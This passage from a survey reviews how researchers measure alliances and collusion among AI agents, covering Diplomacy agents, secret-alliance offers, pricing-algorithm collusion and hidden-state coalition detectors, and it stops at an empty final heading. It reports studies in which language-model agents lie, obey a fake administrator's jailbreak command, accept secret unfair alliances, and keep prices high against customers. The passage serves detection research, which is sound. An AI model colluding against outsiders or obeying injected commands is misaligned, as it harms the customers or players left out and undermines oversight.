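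Duffy and colleagues also asked the agents directly. After each round of talks, each agent privately labeled every other power as Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally, scored from −2 to +2. This avoids having to find promises in free text, but the two sides often give different labels. Kimi K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek gave the same label as the other side 60–70% of the time. GPT-4o gave a lower label than it received in over 40% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one about 40% of the time. A researcher looking for mutual alliances should therefore require both sides to report one. The 60–70% figure doesn't measure how common mutual alliances are, because it also includes pairs that both answered "Neutral" or "Enemy".

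Asking for labels may also affect the game. The program shows each agent its own labels again when the agent writes orders. An agent that has called Austria an ally reads this before deciding whether to attack Austria, so asking for labels may produce some of the loyalty it is supposed to measure.

In an experiment on persuasion, Duffy and colleagues measured success only by changes in these labels. They set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one phase of negotiations to improve its standing. Three models took turns as Turkey, while Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, played the other powers. The researchers told Turkey to use one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak" (a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey). They ran 20 trials of each method with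 each model.

Turkey counted as succeeding with another power if that power moved from "Enemy" to any other label. By this measure, the jailbreak worked 31% of the time and lies 11%. Apologies and lies both did much better than reason, empathy and fairness, which achieved very little. The jailbreak also moved the labels more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary method.

The researchers did not score the orders that followed, so it's unclear whether any model stopped attacking Turkey. A move from "Enemy" to "Unfriendly" counts as a success, but the model may still send the same armies. The jailbreak result is especially hard to interpret. A model that accepts the fake command might write "Ally" because the command seems to require it, then attack as planned. It might also obey Turkey when it writes its orders, which would make the result more worrying than the labels suggest.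 The weak results for reason, empathy and fairness make it unlikely that the labels were improving by themselves.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run, since the program can replay one moment of a game many times. After the talks, the other six powers would write their orders, and the researchers would compare the number of attacks on Turkey with the number in replays where Turkey sent no messages.

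### When joining is the outcome

Other studies report the declaration itself as the result and give agents little or no chance to act on it afterwards, as in Guo and colleagues' study of question-answering teams. Teams were stable in 28.3% of episodes when they were formed at random, 41.8% when the program simply asked agents for their preferences, and 73.2% when a prompt led agents through the costs and benefits of each team in five steps. The models and questions were the same, so much of the stability depended on how the program asked. With the five-step prompt, agents also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, up from 64%. But an agent that consistently preferred a bad team would also make the teams more stable.

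*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) fixes the members of a coalition in advance and studies the agreement they write. The researchers trained language models to represent the three parties that formed the Flemish government in 2019 and had them negotiate on 22 policy topics. About 46% of the resulting provisions appeared at least partly in the real coalition agreement. This comparison tests whether the simulated agreements are plausible, but not whether the parties would keep them, because the simulated parties never govern. About 22% of the provisions had no basis in any party's manifesto or opening position, although roughly a quarter of these still matched the real agreement at least partly. Anyone who treated the final text as a list of what the parties had promised would therefore include provisions that no party had proposed beforehand. A language model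 judged both the matches and the origins of the provisions, and the researchers leave checking its judgments against human experts to future work.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a secret alliance. In four-player games, one agent could accept either a private channel or strategic hints to share with a partner of its choice. The offer described the advantage as secret and unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, but the alliance began only if the chosen partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's acceptances led to an alliance.

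Refusals also depended on the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every offer of a private channel that was described as unfair, but accepted every offer when a neutral description left this out. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

The study examined later play for only four small open-weight models. One of the games was Liar's Bar, in which players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. In the private channel, 73.7% of allies' messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. The allies' overall challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, which is consistent with the pacts, but only a count of challenges against each player would show whether allies challenged their partners less than other players. The study records whether the other eight models accepted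 an alliance, but not how they would have treated their ally.

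## Measuring alliances from moves and payoffs

Researchers can look for alliances in a record of play without reading any messages. They can check whether two agents' actions depend on each other, count how often each agent helps or harms each of the others, or estimate how each agent's moves change the others' payoffs. If the record fits several explanations, researchers can change something, such as an agent's partner, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

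### Dependence between actions

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of rounds in which two agents choose the same action. It needs a benchmark, because agents that favour the same action often agree by chance. If A and B each independently pick the first of two actions with probability 3/4, they agree in 62.5% of rounds on average.

The same agreement rate can also result from mutual cooperation or mutual defection, since the players' moves match in both cases. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), a theoretical study of learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma, gives two records of play with ten matching rounds each. Under its definition, one is competitive and the other collusive.

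Mutual information corrects for chance. If X is A's action and Y is B's, it equals

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

When the actions are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero. Otherwise the result is the number of bits by which knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Agents with more actions to choose from can share more bits, so some researchers divide by the uncertainty in each agent's own actions, its entropy H:

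$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{\sqrt{H(X)\,H(Y)}}$$

This version runs from 0 to 1. Urgun and Gungor use it to measure "action coupling" in their simulated kitchen, averaging over all pairs of agents. In a larger group, the average can hide a coalition. If two of four agents are perfectly coupled and the other five pairs are independent, the average is only 1/6.

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) proposes mutual information as a general sign of collusion. The paper reports that this measure detects varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and it extends the method to poker. The method suits rock-paper-scissors because players do best by being unpredictable, so honest players' moves should share almost no information. Poker is harder because a player often folds in response to someone else's raise, so honest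 players' actions also depend on each other.

Short records inflate estimates of mutual information. Two sellers who choose evenly and independently among fifteen prices would appear to share about 1.4 bits after 100 rounds, and about 0.14 bits after 1,000. An analyst can check for this by shuffling one seller's prices many times and recalculating the estimate after each shuffle, which shows how large it gets by chance.

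Even with unlimited data, both measures can miss alliances or find them where there are none. Consider four pairs of agents:

- Two allies play Odd One Out, where a lone dissenter wins the prize. One differs in odd rounds and the other in even rounds.
- Two other allies in the same game each match the opponent with probability 3/4, at random.
- Two traders who have never interacted both buy when a published index rises and sell when it falls. It rises on half of all days.
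- C and D, from the food example at the start, feed each other every round.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Mutual information | Mutual information given the round number or index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies taking turns | 0% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Allies mixing independently | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Strangers following the index | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| C and D | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The allies that take turns never choose the same action at the same time, but either one's action reveals the other's. The strangers have the same mutual information but no relationship. C and D have zero mutual information because their actions never vary, so observing one gives no new information about the other. Their normalised score is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

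The last column shows conditional mutual information. To calculate it, an analyst splits the record by the value of a public signal S, measures mutual information within each part, and takes the weighted average:

$$I(X;Y \mid S) = \sum_s p(s)\, I(X;Y \mid S=s)$$

Both traders always buy on days when the index rises. Once the analyst knows the index, learning what one trader did adds no information about what the other did, and the apparent connection between them disappears.

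Unfortunately, the same correction removes the real alliance. Given the round number, both turn-takers' actions are certain, so the bit of information they shared disappears too. A rising index may give each trader a reason to buy whatever the other does, but an odd round gives a player no reason to act differently than in an even one unless it expects its partner to do so too. It therefore makes sense to condition on information that directly affects what an action is worth to an agent, and not on signals that matter only because a partner also follows them. Telling these apart requires some understanding of the game.

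Language-model agents often have a common cause that conditioning cannot remove. If two agents share a prompt that stays the same throughout the game, the researcher has no rounds without it to compare and has to run the game again with different prompts.

*The Illusion of Collusion* also proves that if the players' actions are uncorrelated in the long run, its learners never come to find collusion optimal, regardless of the payoffs. If B cooperates equally often whatever A does, A earns more by defecting, and a learner that compares its average payoffs will detect this. But an agent prompted to help B may keep helping no matter what B does.

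### Counting help and harm

Measures of dependence, such as mutual information, have no direction or sign, so two enemies who respond to each other's attacks can score as high as two friends. Counting acts of help and harm avoids this problem, provided the rules of the game make clear which acts are which.

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, measured alliances from moves in 249 online Diplomacy games between human players. They counted a support order for another player's unit as friendly, and invading that player's territory or supporting that player's enemy as hostile. They ignored cases where two players' units tried to enter the same empty province, because allies sometimes arrange such a collision to keep it empty.

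Niculae and colleagues then define relationships from these acts. A stable friendship needs at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of friendship, spanning at least three seasons of game time (a game year has two), with gaps of no more than five seasons between acts. A friendship that ends with at least two hostile acts counts as a betrayal, and the player who attacked first is the betrayer. In the rare cases where both players turn on each other in the same season, it counts as two betrayals.

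A rule like this lets researchers measure betrayal without deciding what the players promised. It also provides a human benchmark for language-model agents. Niculae and colleagues defined friendship more loosely, as a series of friendly acts, and found that friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as hostile pairs were to become friends. Two-season friendships ended 35% of the time, compared with 23% for pairs that had helped each other for ten seasons or more.

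The rule would miss a border pact if the players never supported each other's units. It would also count the armies in Venice and Trieste that support each other for no reason, because it includes all support, whether or not it was useful.

A count of A's friendly acts towards B doesn't show that A favours B, because A may help everybody. A simple correction is to compare B's treatment with everyone else's. Let $h_{AB}$ be the number of times A helped B, minus the number of times it harmed B, divided by the number of chances it had to do either. In a game with n players, A's favouritism towards B is

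$$F_{A\to B} = h_{AB} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k \ne A,B} h_{Ak}$$

In the food example, C feeds D at every opportunity and never feeds A or B, so its favouritism towards D is 1. An agent that feeds everyone equally scores 0, however generous it is. Two agents count as allies only if each one's score towards the other is clearly positive.

The number of chances matters because England can rarely help Turkey in Diplomacy, so an analyst shouldn't read its inaction as unwillingness. If A can reach only one other player, the score is meaningless because there is nobody to compare that player with.

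### Estimating effects on payoffs

Counting acts gives each one the same weight. That is reasonable in Gifting, where every chip has the same value, but in Diplomacy one support order may save a supply centre while another achieves nothing. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, weigh each action by how much it changes every player's prospects.

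Their method needs a value function for each seat at the table, which estimates how much the player there can expect to win from any point in the game. Suppose B raises in poker, and the estimates change from 0 to +3 for A and from 0 to −5 for C. The method credits B with a gain of 3 for A and a loss of 5 for C. Adding up these changes over all of agent k's actions in a hand gives k's effect on agent j:

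$$C(j,k) = \sum_{\text{actions } a \text{ by } k} \left[V_j(\text{after } a) - V_j(\text{before } a)\right]$$

The results form a "collusion table". Each column shows whose actions caused an effect, and each row shows who gained or lost. Dealing cards also changes the players' prospects, so chance has its own column. Mazrooei and colleagues give this example for a single hand:

| Effect on | From A | From B | From C | From chance | Total |
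|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| **B** | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| **C** | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its row totals and scores require +1.)

A and B each acted in ways that helped the other and hurt C, but C had good cards and won the hand, while A and B both lost. Someone looking only at the winnings would not suspect A and B of working together.

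Mazrooei and colleagues derive two scores from the table. The total-impact score adds up the two agents' effects on themselves and each other. For A and B, it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal-impact score measures how much better each agent treats its partner than it treats the others, like the favouritism score above but in units of payoff. A's actions gave B 8 − (−5) = 13 more than they gave C, and B's gave A 13 − (−7) = 20 more than they gave C, so the pair scores 13 + 20 = 33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures.

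To test the method, Mazrooei and colleagues made strong and weak versions of seven types of poker agent, then had every possible trio of the 14 agents play a million hands of a small version of Texas Hold'em. One strong pair and one weak pair were real colluders, trained with reward coupling at a weight of 0.9. Other agents were "accidental colluders", which always played to help the player on their right, or always the player on their left.

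The table below gives the scores from one of the two value functions tried, in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand.

| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 | 109.2 |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Strong and weak agents that help the player on their right | 37.5 | 119.6 |
| Strong agents that help the right and left | 34.9 | 22.0 |
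| Next-highest of the 91 pairs | 9.2 | 5.4 |

The weak colluders are the best evidence for the method. They lost money over the whole experiment, though less than the other weak agents, so a search for suspicious profits would have overlooked them. The method also gave similar results with a different value function, and when limited to 100,000 hands per trio.

The method cannot distinguish deliberate colluders from accidental ones. On total impact, the weak colluders score only 1.1 points higher than an accidental pair, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±15. Mazrooei and colleagues present the scores as a way to decide which pairs a human should investigate, not as proof of collusion.

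A similar problem arose in a tournament for computer strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes three low-ranked entries that looked like accomplices because they let certain successful strategies exploit them but not others. This happened by accident, because the successful strategies had a routine for correcting errors that triggered the exploitable behaviour. The paper concludes that collusion is "essentially undetectable" among such strategies, because nobody can condemn a strategy for behaviour that is reasonable in itself.

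This conclusion is probably right about intentions, but a researcher who can rerun the games can run tests that aren't possible with the scores alone. For example, if a poker agent is colluding by accident, moving it to another seat changes whom it helps, whereas a real colluder keeps helping its partner.

### Swapping partners and replaying positions

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a systematic partner-swap test called joint policy correlation. They train a pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, then have each first player play with each second player. The results form a square matrix with the original pairs on the diagonal. If $\bar D$ is the average joint reward on the diagonal and $\bar O$ is the average elsewhere, the proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

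$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

In laser tag, where agents earn points by hitting each other with light beams, the original pairs averaged 30.44 points on one small map, while the mixed pairs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss reached 71.7% on another map. It was only 0.3% in a game where agents collected apples and 2.2% in a pathfinding game that rewarded both agents when both reached their destinations.

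The test detects habits that only work with a particular partner, so the loss is not a measure of alliance. The pathfinding agents had entirely shared interests and lost almost nothing when they changed partners. The laser-tag agents lost far more, although they were opponents who earned their points by shooting each other. Lanctot and colleagues regard these habits as a form of overfitting, and show that training against a wider mixture of policies reduces the loss on the first map to 5.5%.

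To test whether agent A is allied with agent B, a researcher needs a third agent in the game and has to measure how much A helps B instead of total reward. The researcher can then replace B with a stranger. If A stops helping, the help was for B. If A helps the stranger just as much, A is either generous to everyone or helps whoever holds B's role in the game.

Language-model agents usually haven't trained together, so any relationship they have built up is in the transcript. A researcher can therefore change which agent appears to have helped another by editing the text. Suppose agent B has helped agent A, and agent C has not. The researcher could give one copy of A the real history and another copy the same history with B's and C's names swapped. If A is loyal to the agent that helped it, the first copy should favor B and the second should favor C.

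Duffy and colleagues make this kind of experiment practical with a method they call Critical State Analysis. They save one position from a Diplomacy game and replay a single phase between 30 and 120 times under each condition. This uses about 1/80 of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to play the same number of complete games.

Repeating the replay matters because a language model may choose different moves from the same position. If A attacks B in half of 30 replays, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. With 120 replays, it is about 9. The method can therefore detect a large change in A's behaviour but may miss a modest preference for B. It also measures loyalty only in the chosen position. A might leave B alone in a quiet spring turn but attack as soon as B leaves a supply centre undefended.

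### Pricing algorithms: forcing a deviation and retraining

Tests like these matter most when agents declare nothing, as in the many pricing studies where agents send no messages. Two sellers set prices at the same time, and customers tend to buy from the cheaper one. If the goods are identical, the cheaper seller gets every sale, so each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to cost. If the goods differ, competitive prices are somewhat higher. An alliance between the sellers hurts the customers, who are the outsiders here.

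*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes autonomous algorithmic collusion as algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. High prices are enough to meet this standard, but showing that the sellers are cooperating also requires finding out what stops each of them from undercutting the other.

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, studied this with Q-learning sellers. Each seller keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, and tries other prices less often as it learns. In earlier work, sellers of this kind that were given each other's last price learned to charge high prices and punish undercutting.

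One proposed remedy is to ban algorithms that respond to a rival's past prices. Courthoud therefore made his sellers "blind", so each saw only its own last price. Across 100 simulations, their prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

He then forced one seller to undercut for a single period. Its rival could not see this and kept its price the same. But the seller that had undercut in effect punished itself, dropping its price even further in the next period and losing profit before going back to the high price.

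This odd habit survives because a seller rarely experiments twice in a row late in training. It tries a lower price, earns more for one period, and then follows its habit of cutting further, which costs it money. Since it almost never tries undercutting without this second cut, the value of undercutting in its table stays low.

Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. The sellers keep prices high through rewards and punishments, and customers pay as much as they would if the sellers had an agreement. But a blind seller would use the same strategy against any rival, so it is hard to describe the pair as favouring each other. A forced deviation shows this clearly, whereas the price record alone would not.

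Courthoud's second test is to freeze one seller and retrain the other from scratch. If the frozen seller is keeping its price high as part of a collusive scheme, the retrained one should find a way to exploit it. This happened with both blind and sighted sellers. When the frozen seller always charged the competitive price, the retrained seller found no better strategy.

The test could wrongly indicate collusion, since a frozen seller may be exploitable simply because it is bad at pricing. The only control case was a seller that already charged the competitive price. The test could also miss well-designed collusion, because if the frozen seller punishes all undercutting so effectively that cooperation is the best response, retraining will not find a more profitable strategy. Courthoud acknowledges that the method relies on the collusive strategies being imperfect.

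Retraining sellers in a real market would be expensive, and their rivals would have to keep their strategies fixed during the retraining. Courthoud therefore also retrained a seller on its own recent records, using the latest observation of what followed each price in each situation. The retrained seller again chose more competitive prices if the original pair had colluded. For sighted sellers, however, its profits did not rise significantly, so this version provides weaker evidence.

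### Auditing a pricing policy as a graph

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, look for punishment without forcing deviations one by one. They record the price that each of two frozen pricing policies would set after every possible pair of last-period prices. Each pair becomes a point in a graph, with an arrow to the pair that would follow. Wherever the sellers start, the arrows eventually lead to a price pair or a cycle of pairs that repeats.

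With three possible prices, there are nine pairs, each a point in the graph. If two sellers always charge the low price, all nine points lead directly to "low, low". In one collusive graph, the sellers normally both charge the high price. Only "high, high" and "low, low" lead directly to "high, high". The other seven points lead to "low, low", where both sellers charge the low price for one period as a punishment before returning to the high one.

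Eschenbaum and Meylahn turn this pattern into two measures. Maximum betweenness is the largest number of starting points whose return paths pass through the same point outside the final cycle. It is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the collusive one. Attractor in-degree is the number of points that lead directly into the final pair, or the average if there is a cycle. It is 9 in the competitive example and 2 in the collusive one.

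They compared these measures with a Collusion Index based on profits:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the monopoly profit. Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning policies, the index correlated with betweenness at +0.67 and with in-degree at −0.67, so each measure alone accounts for a little under half of the variation in the index. An auditor can learn the most from these measures when the sellers value future profits highly, and almost nothing when they don't.

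As a further check, they paired policies from different training runs. The average index was 0.65 for the original pairs and 0.14 for the new ones. This partner-swap test clearly shows that the high prices depended on who the rival was. As in laser tag, though, the test shows that the policies fitted each other but doesn't by itself show that they had an understanding.

The audit can miss collusion when sellers respond to undercutting by competing forever, because their graph then has a separate collusive part that the measures ignore. This was true of 27 of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classed as competitive in their three-price game, although learned policies rarely had this form. They also stress that a suspicious graph is "not a finding of collusion", since a bottleneck may come from an operational constraint or from an arbitrary response to prices that rarely occur.

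The audit would be difficult to apply to language-model sellers. The graph needs one response to each situation, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. The number of situations also grows quickly with the length of memory. Two sellers with fifteen prices and a memory of one period have 225 situations, and with a memory of two periods they have 50,625. A model that reads a long price history along with its own notes has far too many situations to list, so an auditor would have to sample them.

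### Language models as sellers

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied language-model sellers in the most competitive version of the pricing game, where goods are identical and the lowest price takes the whole market. They first ran 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms. Most ended up near the competitive price, but two copies of an algorithm called UCB stayed close to the maximum, with an average price of 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest allowed price).

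These copies learned only from their own profits, so they could not have been responding to each other's posted prices. The high price probably arose because UCB makes few random choices. Two copies that start out alike and charge the same price earn the same profit, and so make the same choice again. If so, the high price has a common cause, much like the traders' purchases, and forcing one copy to deviate could break the pattern.

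With language models, the outcome depended on how Bichler and colleagues connected them to the market. In one set-up, the model chose a single price every period after reading the raw history, including its rival's prices, and two such sellers kept prices high. In another, the model read a summary and gave a probability for each price, and a program used those probabilities for the next 25 periods. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. Because the set-ups differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that an auditor cannot predict the outcome from the model alone.

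The second kind of seller also earned more than algorithms that learned more slowly, by undercutting them while their prices were still high. It could exploit them because they had not finished learning, and a retraining test could mistakenly indicate collusion in this same situation.

Bichler and colleagues found a more complicated pattern, which they call "anchor-and-harvest", when they paired a seller that chose single prices from the raw history with one that gave probabilities every period and could not see its rival's prices. The first seller sometimes set a very high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. Occasionally, the first seller briefly lowered its price to win some sales, or went back to the maximum.

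The measures in this section would give conflicting results for such a pair. Their prices differ whenever one undercuts the other, so the agreement rate is low. Each undercut takes the rival's sales, so a count of help and harm would make them look like enemies. Yet both sellers' prices can stay above cost, which suggests an alliance against the customers. The language-model sellers also set high anchors against simple programs that just undercut the last price and cannot agree to anything.

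Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific legal meaning. A second, practical reason for caution is that many of these studies pair identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points this out, then tests how well collusion among agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 survives differences between them. Two copies of one model that read the same price history may settle on the same high price because they reason alike. To test whether they also respond to each other, a researcher could replay one period many times, leaving the rival's last price unchanged in half of the replays and lowering it in the rest.

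## Looking for coalitions in the models' internal states

Researchers with access to the models can also look for coalitions in the models' hidden states, the numbers each layer of a neural network produces as it processes an input. If agent A's hidden states carry information about agent B's, something must link the two, even if their actions look unrelated.

Berg, Schneider and Bailey built a coalition detector based on this idea in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*. They tested it on agents with tied rewards, agents trained separately, and a language model given text about teams.

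### How the detector works

For the trained agents, the researchers play 150 episodes and record the 32 numbers in each agent's hidden layer. They sort the values of each number into eight bins and pick eight of the 32 numbers at random from each agent. For any two agents, this gives 64 pairs of numbers, with one number from each agent. They estimate the mutual information for each pair, as one would for two agents' actions, and average the results.

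They do this for every pair of agents and treat the averages as a graph, in which each agent is a point and the line between two agents has a weight equal to their mutual information. The detector then looks for the weakest boundary in the graph. Choosing the split that cuts the least total weight would often just remove one poorly connected agent. The detector therefore aims for a low normalized cut:

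$$\text{Ncut}(S,T) = \frac{\text{cut}(S,T)}{\text{vol}(S)} + \frac{\text{cut}(S,T)}{\text{vol}(T)}$$

Here cut(S,T) is the total weight of the lines between S and T, and vol(S) is the sum of the weights of all lines attached to each agent in S, so a line between two members counts twice.

Suppose A and B share 0.5 bits, C and D share 0.5 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1. Separating A and B from C and D cuts links with a total weight of 0.4, and each side has a volume of 1.4, so the score is 0.57. Separating A from the other three scores 1.33, and separating A and C from B and D scores 1.71. The first split is the best because its score is the lowest.

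Twelve agents can be split into two groups in 2,047 ways, which is few enough to check them all, but forty agents can be split in more than 500 billion ways. The detector therefore uses a standard approximation that gives each agent a number, called its coordinate in the Fiedler vector. Tightly connected agents tend to get similar numbers. Agents with positive numbers go in one group and agents with negative numbers go in the other. Repeating the procedure within each group can reveal smaller groups.

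This calculation returns a split even when there is no coalition. Berg and colleagues therefore also report a ratio, R, which divides the average mutual information between agents on the same side by the average between agents on opposite sides. In the example above, R is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If R is close to 1, agents share about as much information across the split as within each side, so the split is little evidence of a coalition.

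### Twelve agents with tied rewards

The main experiment had twelve agents in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. In every episode, each agent saw its own identity, a target shared by its group and another shared by its pair, then chose one of four actions. Its reward depended on how many members of its group chose the group's most common action, with a bonus of 0.5 if it matched its partner. By episode 5,000, all four members of a group chose the same action more than 95% of the time.

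Berg and colleagues ran the detector after 20,000 episodes, in five training runs with different random seeds. A two-way split cannot separate three groups at once, so they counted a split as clean if it kept every group together. The split was clean in four runs and put one agent on the wrong side in the fifth. They report that applying the detector again within each side recovered all six pairs in every run.

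The perfect score for pairs is hard to reconcile with the fifth run. The first split separated the misplaced agent from its partner, and splitting each side again cannot reunite them. The second stage may have started from the designed groups rather than the detected ones.

In a longer version of the experiment, two agents from different groups swapped places at episode 10,000. The average reward dipped briefly and then recovered. In all five runs, each agent's hidden states came to share more information with its new group than with its old one, and the detector recovered the new groups and pairs. Berg and colleagues conclude that the detector can track a reorganization that causes no lasting change in behaviour. The average reward showed no lasting change, but a record of whose actions matched would probably have shown the swap too, because group members learn to choose the same action.

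### Agreement without coupling

Berg and colleagues also tested agents that behave alike but have no connection to each other. They randomly generated three fixed rules, each turning eight input numbers into one of four actions, and trained four agents to imitate each rule. Every agent learned separately, exchanged no messages, and received no reward that depended on another agent. Given the same input, agents trained on the same rule chose the same action 98.4% of the time.

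When applied to these actions, two standard clustering methods each found three groups that matched the three rules exactly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00. This index measures how often two groupings agree, across all pairs of agents, on whether a pair belongs together. It corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, so identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0.

The detector scored only 0.22 on the hidden states, which Berg and colleagues count as a correct rejection. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because even a two-way split that cleanly separated one of the three groups from the other two would score only 0.52. The ratio R is clearer evidence, since its value of 1.01 means the detector found practically no boundary.

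This result depended on giving each agent its own random input during the measurement. If two agents have learned the same rule and read the same input, their hidden states change together because the input changes, like the purchases of the two traders who follow an index. When Berg and colleagues repeated the measurement with shared inputs, the three groups appeared clearly in the hidden states.

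They did not apply the same precaution to the agents with tied rewards, whose groups shared targets during the measurement. Those agents' networks have no memory and never see what other agents do, so after training only the shared targets can link their hidden states within an episode. If each agent received its own random targets, the hidden states would be independent and the detector should find no coalition, however closely training had tied the agents' rewards.

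The detector may therefore have found which agents saw the same target rather than which had learned to cooperate. This could also explain the swap, since an agent that changes groups presumably starts receiving its new group's target. A better control would keep the shared targets but reward each agent for a private task, with nothing to gain from matching the others. If the detector still found three groups, it would be detecting something other than tied rewards.

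### Do separately trained agents lack a coalition?

Under Berg and colleagues' definition, the separately trained agents have no coalition because their hidden states are not coupled. They also have no coalition in the sense of favouring each other over outsiders, because they never interact and so cannot help or harm anyone. The experiment cannot show what they would do if they interacted.

Two agents could be trained separately to help anyone wearing a blue badge, and both could wear one. If a researcher measured them on independent inputs before they met, their hidden states would share no information. But in a game with two agents without badges, they would help each other from the first round, forming an enacted alliance that the measurement had missed. Agents' hidden states can also share information without an alliance, as they do when the agents are rivals at poker.

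There is some evidence that similar models work well together without earlier contact. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly 23 language models represent the same texts internally. They had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself, play four games that reward cooperation or coordination. More similar pairs generally did better, even after the researchers accounted for model size and differences in performance. In a word-guessing game, they estimate that the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar. These results suggest that agents can coordinate without first becoming coupled, but they don't show that similar models are allies, because the games had no third player to exclude.

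*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion by what agents do. Agents collude if communication, which can include observing each other's past actions, leads them to take harmful actions. Ideally, a researcher would also show that removing the communication stops the harm. The separately trained agents don't meet this definition because they never communicate. The agents with blue badges might not meet it either, if they would help each other without observing anything the other had done. A researcher who cares about harm to outsiders would still want to detect them.

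### Team labels against described behaviour

Berg and colleagues then applied the detector to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with about 600 million parameters. They wrote prompts about four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated the model's hidden state at each name as if it belonged to a separate agent, although the experiment had no interacting agents. They took the hidden states from layer 14 of 28.

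Each condition used five sets of 200 prompts with varied wording. The researchers shuffled which name had which role and, where the prompts described two teams, which team came first. The table shows how often the detector found the split into two pairs. In the conditions with no separate teams, a match could happen only by chance.

| What the prompt describes | Sets where the split matched the two pairs | R |
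|---|---|---|
| Two labelled teams | 5 of 5 | 1.086 |
| One team of four | 1 of 5 | 1.004 |
| Two pairs working together, without team labels | 5 of 5 | 1.075 |
| All four working together, without team labels | 0 of 5 | 1.009 |

The effect is small but consistent. Teammates' hidden states share 8–9% more information than those of agents on different teams, although the paper elsewhere gives R as 1.16 for the labelled teams. When prompts described a change of teams, the detector found the new teams in all five sets.

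In the most interesting prompts, the team labels conflicted with the described behaviour. Alice and Bob were on one team and Carol and Dave on the other, but Alice worked closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone. In all five sets, the split followed the team labels unless the researchers removed them, in which case it followed the described interactions.

A detector that looks for alliances in a model's hidden states can be seriously misled if the prompt names the model's allies. Suppose agent A's prompt calls B its ally, but A has attacked B for ten rounds. The detector might still group A with B because the label is in the prompt. It would then report the alliance the experimenter stated and miss that A was not acting on it. One check is to swap the labels in half of the runs while keeping the history of play the same. If the detector's grouping changes with the labels, it is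 not evidence of how the agents have treated each other.

Comparing the detector with a simple program given only the prompt and the record of moves would also help. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) makes a similar comparison. A predictor given only the game's observable features identified an opponent's strategy almost as well as one using the model's hidden states. For quantities that take more calculation, such as the game's equilibrium, the hidden states contained information that the simple predictor could not recover. A coalition detector would need a similar advantage over the simple program to justify looking inside the model.

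The prompts' wording may also favour labels. Qwen3-0.6B processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at a name can only reflect the text up to that point. If the hidden states are recorded at names in a sentence about teams, they cannot reflect interactions described later. Teammates also tend to appear in the same sentence, as in "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob", and changing which team comes first does not alter this. Prompts that mention opponents together and teammates apart would help separate these explanations.

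Even the result without labels should be interpreted with some care. The detector put Bob and Dave on the same side, although both worked alone. It has to divide all the agents into two groups, so it cannot represent one pair and two agents with no allies.

### Tests on interacting language models

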